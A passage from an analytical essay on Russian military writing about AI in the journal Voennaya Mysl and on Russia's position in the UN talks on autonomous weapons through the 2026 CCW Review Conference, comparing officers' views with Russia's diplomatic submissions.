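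Fear of falling behind the United States makes it hard to wait years for any of these remedies. Bendett reports that in 2021 ministry officials described AI as a means by which leading countries, above all the United States, sought "global domination". The journal covered American work closely, and in October 2021 it published S. V. Ionov's article on the Pentagon's plans for automated command. Puranen and Kukkola cite A. V. Kopylov and I. V. Vasilyev's article in the April 2021 issue, among others, for the view that Russia needs military AI despite the risk of an arms race, because lagging behind would endanger its security and sovereignty.

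### A comparison with Chinese writing

Puranen and Kukkola looked for the beliefs that such articles have in common. They searched Russian military periodicals from January 2014 to October 2024, marked the references to AI, sorted them into themes, and condensed the themes into seven "core assumptions":

- AI will bring learning and adaptation to command systems;
- robots will fill the battlefield;
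- AI can have effects out of proportion to its cost;
- success in war and peace depends on information superiority;
- AI will greatly change the quality of military power;
- it will affect nuclear deterrence and strategic stability;
- a great power needs its own AI to remain sovereign.

This study is qualitative, so it can show that some authors held a belief, but not what share of them held it or whether that share grew. The seven assumptions also do not describe Voennaya Mysl alone.

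The Russian authors look conservative compared with Chinese authors, whose books and articles from the same period Puranen and Kukkola also studied. Chinese authors foresee "hybrid intelligence", in which commanders and machines think together, and expect AI to break up traditional military units into changing networks of people and robots. Russian authors usually give AI a supporting role in command and hardly discuss how it would change military organisation. They also look less far ahead. Puranen and Kukkola conclude that the Russians see AI as an important tool, but not as what defines future war.

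That conclusion is in some tension with the assumption that AI will greatly change military power. Puranen and Kukkola partly resolve this by explaining that some Russian authors expect AI to multiply the strength of existing weapons, while others expect a new kind of power. Burenok's talk of radical change puts him closer to the second group, although the systems he described mostly help people do work that armies already do.

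Puranen and Kukkola also find that Russian authors see AI more as a threat than an opportunity. They suggest this may be because China, as a rising power, has more to gain than Russia from upsetting the present order. Two of the seven Russian assumptions, those on deterrence and sovereignty, are largely about protecting what Russia has. The finding is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' reading of the texts, not on a count of hopeful and fearful passages. It also fits some authors better than others, since the five- to fifteen-fold claim is a hopeful one.

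### Did they see AI as a cheap answer to the West?

Some Western scholars have put more emphasis on the opportunities AI offers Russia. Julien Nocetti and Katarzyna Zysk, as summarised by Puranen and Kukkola, argue that Russia sees AI as a possible "asymmetric" response. In their view, Russia cannot afford to match Western forces weapon for weapon, so it would use AI to exploit their weaknesses cheaply and by surprise. Kukkola had taken a similar position in his earlier work.

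Yet he and Puranen acknowledge that Russian authors do not often connect AI with an asymmetric response. They see the connection mainly where authors present AI as both a decisive opportunity and a critical threat. One of their examples is a 2019 article in Voennaya Mysl by V. V. Selivanov and Yu. D. Ilyin on how to devise asymmetric responses to a technologically advanced enemy. Its title shows that the journal took asymmetric strategy seriously, but does not show that AI was central to it.

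Aleksey Bytyev and Lyudmila Smirnova made the point more directly in a 2019 article in another periodical, the weekly *Voenno-Promyshlennyy Kurier* ("Military-Industrial Courier"), which Nadibaidze quotes. They called for "more efficient and less costly ways" to counter threats and argued that Russia should concentrate on a few key trends instead of trying to catch up in everything. Nadibaidze reasons that AI would undoubtedly be one of those trends.

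The asymmetric view therefore reasonably explains why AI would appeal to a country with Russia's budget, but it overstates what contributors to Voennaya Mysl wrote. Chinese authors come much closer to stating it outright. Many of those Puranen and Kukkola studied believe that China could use AI to leap from a trailing position to a leading one, and challenge American dominance even if only a small part of Chinese forces had the technology.

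## How do the articles relate to Russia's position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons?

Russia has opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons throughout the UN talks. Its diplomats argue that existing humanitarian law already covers such weapons, that each state can check its own, and that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the right place to discuss them. Much of what officers wrote in Voennaya Mysl is compatible with that position. The main exception is Glukhov's August 2022 article, because he thought the law had serious gaps.

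### What Russia has told other governments

Russia presented its approach in a working paper for the GGE's March 2024 session, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and gave the details in a submission to the UN Secretary-General the same year. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), reduces the Russian position to two propositions: people must remain accountable for lethal force, and each state decides for itself how to ensure this.

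In the UN talks, Russia defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for combat and support missions in which the operator takes no part. It wants no special restrictions on existing "highly automated" systems, and argues that automation makes them accurate enough to be used lawfully. The Red Cross, by contrast, defines autonomous weapons only by whether they select and attack targets by themselves.

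The Russian definition excludes ordnance, which could include drones that explode on their targets. Russia might therefore argue that the V2U falls outside the definition, even if nobody controls it in flight. The definition also covers non-lethal machines, such as driverless supply trucks, because it includes support missions.

Russia calls human control an important constraint on autonomous weapons. It wants "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to be able to change what the weapon is doing or switch it off, which would allow another computer to do so instead of a person. It adds that control need not be direct, and lists eight ways to exercise it. Some, such as limits on the types of target or on the area and duration of an attack, would restrain a weapon after launch, while others, such as checks on production and disposal, have little to do with any particular attack.

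The same submission recommends that an operator monitor the weapon continuously and be able to end its mission. This is a stronger safeguard than most of the eight. It is also hard to reconcile with the definition, because a weapon under constant monitoring does not operate without an operator's involvement.

Russia relies on existing law, which bans indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks and requires precautions to protect civilians. It also points to Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be legal. Article 36 doesn't prescribe how to conduct these reviews or oblige a state to publish them. Russia doesn't want either requirement added and offers only a voluntary exchange of good practice. According to Mako, Russia says that it carries out the reviews, but other states can't verify this without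 published results.

### How little the position has changed

The PIR Center's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), a Russian account of the talks, traces the narrow definition back to their start. States met informally from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the GGE. In 2019 they approved eleven guiding principles by consensus. The principles are not legally binding, but they confirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. By 2019 Russian diplomats were already arguing that automation would protect civilians by making weapons more accurate. The Russian Federation's *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) maintained that existing rules were sufficient and that humanitarian law needed no adapting.

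Since then, Russia has mostly widened its argument. In 2025 it applied nearly the same text to all weapons with AI. In 2024 it had rejected "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement" as political terms with no general relation to law. In 2025 it also rejected "context-appropriate human control and judgement", along with predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Yet its list of ways to exercise control still began with "increased reliability". Russia evidently objects to a common standard by which other states could judge weapons, rather than to reliability itself.

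In June 2026 Russia said it did not object to a UN dialogue on military AI, and proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every member state. It wanted the GGE to continue its work under a new mandate after 2026. It still considered restrictions premature until states agreed on basic terms, including the meaning of "AI".

### Glukhov's case for new rules

Glukhov's article, on pages 73 to 85 of the August issue, begins in CNA's translation with what the United States and Russia were building. The Pentagon had about 600 AI projects and had increased its investment in them from $600 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in the 2021 budget year. The Russian ministry had planned to spend a little over 152 million roubles (then about $2 million) on AI research that year. The two figures probably cover different things, and the ministry had also ordered a military AI system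 for 387.8 million roubles. The gap is still very large, and Glukhov gave both figures without commenting on it.

He compared programmes, not legal systems, and did not examine American rules on autonomous weapons. He thought that foreign research on the "law of robots" could not simply be applied to Russia, because its legislation, economy and state policy are different. He also thought civilian rules were unsuitable, because a self-driving car is supposed to cause as little harm as possible, while a military robot causes harm on purpose.

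Glukhov's legal argument starts from Article 54 of the Russian constitution, under which nobody can be held responsible for an act that was not an offence at the time. If no rules govern the use of military AI, nobody is liable for how it is used. Russia promised a legal framework in its 2019 national AI strategy, but Glukhov found that it dealt mainly with civil matters such as the rights to AI products and compensation for damage.

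He then cited the CCW for the principle that an army's choice of weapons is not unlimited. He reviewed existing international bans on weapons, from explosive bullets to blinding lasers, and found that none directly covers AI. He did not mention the GGE, which had been meeting for five years by then, or any of Russia's papers for it.

Besides rules on firing for operators and machines, Glukhov wanted the state to decide which areas of military activity may use AI, which significant decisions a person must make, and who may own the technology. He also wanted it to divide responsibility for harm between the state, the military command and the manufacturer. Self-learning software makes this difficult, because a developer can't answer for a program that has since rewritten itself and an operator can't fully control a machine whose rules he doesn't know. Glukhov thought compulsory insurance might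 also need changing.

He agreed with Elon Musk that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and wanted the state to regulate it before something went wrong. But he ended by predicting that whoever wins the race for AI will have a critical, perhaps undeniable, military advantage. He wanted Russia to compete in that race under legal rules.

### Where the officers and the diplomats differ

The officers writing in the journal and Russia's diplomats both separate automation from something more advanced. Burenok and Glukhov distinguished the two by whether a machine can decide under uncertainty and learn, while the diplomats go by whether an operator takes part. Officers also described degrees of autonomy, but the diplomats count only the most extreme degree, which excludes nearly everything Russia has in service from the discussion.

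The diplomats' flexible wording on human control fits the 2019 articles fairly well. Russia's list of indirect methods would allow the "passive control" that Dulnev and his co-authors described. It would do little to address Glukhov's worry about the operator who presses whatever button the computer recommends. Such an operator is trained, present and able to intervene, so he satisfies the Russian list even though he exercises hardly any judgement.

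They also disagree about what people contribute. In its 2024 and 2025 submissions, Russia names an operator's "moral, religious, and ethical attitudes" among the causes of harm that autonomous systems could reduce. Glukhov thought that only a human can show mercy and saw this as a reason to keep people involved. The diplomats are right that anger and prejudice lead soldiers to commit crimes, but Russia's argument leaves out that moral attitudes also stop soldiers from committing them.

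The articles conflict most sharply with Russia's UN position on the state of Russian law. In 2025 Russia told the Secretary-General that its legislation "fully provides for" the 2019 guiding principles. In 2022 Glukhov had written in the Defence Ministry's journal that Russia had no special regulation of military AI and that the criteria for criminal liability were undefined. New laws may have filled this gap by 2025, but Russia named none in its submission. Russia's diplomats also place responsibility on the official who assigns the weapon's mission and orders its use. Burenok had doubted that this was fair, and Glukhov treated the question of responsibility as open.

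Glukhov regretted the absence of international treaties on new military technology, but nearly all his proposals were for national law, which is where Russia tells the UN such rules belong. Russian diplomats could therefore accept all his proposals and still vote against a treaty.

The articles and Russia's position at the UN share a fear of falling behind, though the diplomats present it as a matter of fairness and Kopylov and Vasilyev wrote about security. In its June 2026 paper, Russia objected to Western standards for "responsible" military AI, arguing that they would leave the leading countries free to act while holding back "undesirable" ones. It also asked for equal access to AI for developing countries.

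### Did one influence the other?

These similarities don't show that either the journal or the diplomats influenced the other. Russia's submissions of 2024 and 2025 and its June 2026 paper cite no article from Voennaya Mysl, and Glukhov cited none of Russia's papers. The timing also makes it less likely that he shaped Russia's position, since its main arguments were in place by 2021. A common background could explain most of the overlap. Officers and diplomats serve the same government, follow the same American programmes and have the same interest in keeping Russia's options open.

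The diplomats also have separate outlets for their legal reasoning. Ivanov, Korzhenyak and Lapikhina (2021), who work at Moscow's diplomatic university and the Foreign Ministry, published an article on autonomous weapons in a Russian journal of international law.

The Defence Ministry's 2022 concept for developing and using weapons with AI is a better candidate for a link. Russia cited it in the 2025 submission as evidence that its forces observe humanitarian law, but gave only the title and the year. Mako writes that the concept contains internal guidelines on human accountability, but does not quote any. It is therefore unclear whether the ministry adopted anything like Glukhov's proposals. Even if it did, the concept is a policy document, whereas he proposed binding law with penalties.

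Nadibaidze offered another explanation in 2022, based on Russia's statements at the CCW since 2014. She argued that Russia's idea of itself as a great power guides its position. Russia, she wrote, wants a world with several centres of power and wants other states to recognise it as an equal in making the rules. The later papers fit this well. In 2025 Russia called the summits on responsible military AI "destructive", partly because a group of Western states organised them without major developers such as Russia.

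Her explanation accounts for Russia's choice of forum better than for its rejection of binding limits. Any state that wanted to keep developing autonomous weapons might reject limits, whatever its view of itself. The United States, which does not want a multipolar world, has also resisted a treaty.

### The critics and Russia's answer

In November 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution on the urgent need to address autonomous weapons. The *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) gives the vote as 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, India, Mali and Niger voted against it, and China abstained. Russia also opposed the next year's resolution, which the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) said was intended to undermine the GGE.

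Critics reply that Russia defends the GGE because nothing can pass there without its consent. In its *CCW Report* on the March 2024 session, the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will accused a handful of states of never intending to let the GGE negotiate a treaty. That November, a dispute over observers kept the CCW's annual meeting from confirming its rules of procedure. According to Reaching Critical Will, many delegations, including the American one, spoke in support of the observers.

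The critics have a good point about definitions in particular. Russia says that states should not discuss restrictions until they agree on terms, but the consensus rule lets Russia block that agreement indefinitely.

Russia argues that consensus protects every state's security interests, and that rules adopted without the main military powers would achieve little. It also says that appeals to humanity and the public conscience are not enough on their own to justify banning a weapon. It believes states should instead apply existing law in good faith.

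Mako tests that last claim against the war in Ukraine, where short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120 percent more casualties than in 2024. His strongest example is a drone that an operator steers through a fibre-optic cable. Because the cable can't be jammed, the operator can call off an attack at any moment, which is the kind of intervention Russia recommends. Russian forces have nevertheless used such drones to hunt civilians.

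This is strong evidence against relying on Russia's good faith, but much weaker evidence about autonomy, because people chose those targets. A treaty requiring meaningful human control would not have prevented these attacks, since the operators had plenty of control and misused it.

### The talks of 2026

The GGE's mandate was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2024). By September 2026 most states supported a draft text. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) cited diplomatic sources who said the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. States were still arguing about the word "lethality" and a section on human judgement and control.

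A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution but now wanted something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and it formally approached at least six countries to seek support for its view of the draft. Russia, India and Turkey took the same side.

The Washington Post later reported on deletions made to the text on the last day. Tan's *US and Russia Reported to Have Weakened Safety Clauses in UN Talks on AI Weapons* (2026), a Chinese-language summary for the news agency Xinhua, lists three of them. The draft had required the weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, instructed states to consider ethics when using them, and called for a person to review targets identified by an AI system before an attack. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller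 delegations could not keep up with the edits. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarizes the same story, so the two summaries do not confirm each other, and both depend on the Post's three sources and the documents it saw.

The report is plausible in Russia's case, since Russia publicly rejected predictability and reliability as standards in 2025 and objected to ethical considerations in June 2026. It is more surprising in the case of the United States because, according to Tan, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contained provisions similar to those US diplomats helped to delete, although President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June. Human review of targets is also close to what Glukhov wanted Russian law to require.

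The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the first day in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiating binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is the most detailed.

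Early in the week, a clear majority supported the proposal for a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the text included "consider and formulate", the phrase from the old mandate, as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night, the treaty's supporters accepted "instrument", which need not be binding, in place of "protocol". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still contained "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

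Løvold also blames the United States for weakening the text earlier in the week, but he says Russia was the one holding out at the end. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", while conceding that it might fall short. Campaigners quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) saw it as only two more years of delay.

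The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, because states are now supposed to produce an instrument by 2028 and not just elements of one. But NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) notes that the instrument's rules could turn out to be optional, and any of the 128 parties can still block them. Russia had asked in June for the talks to continue within the CCW, by consensus and without a commitment to restrictions, and it got all three in November.
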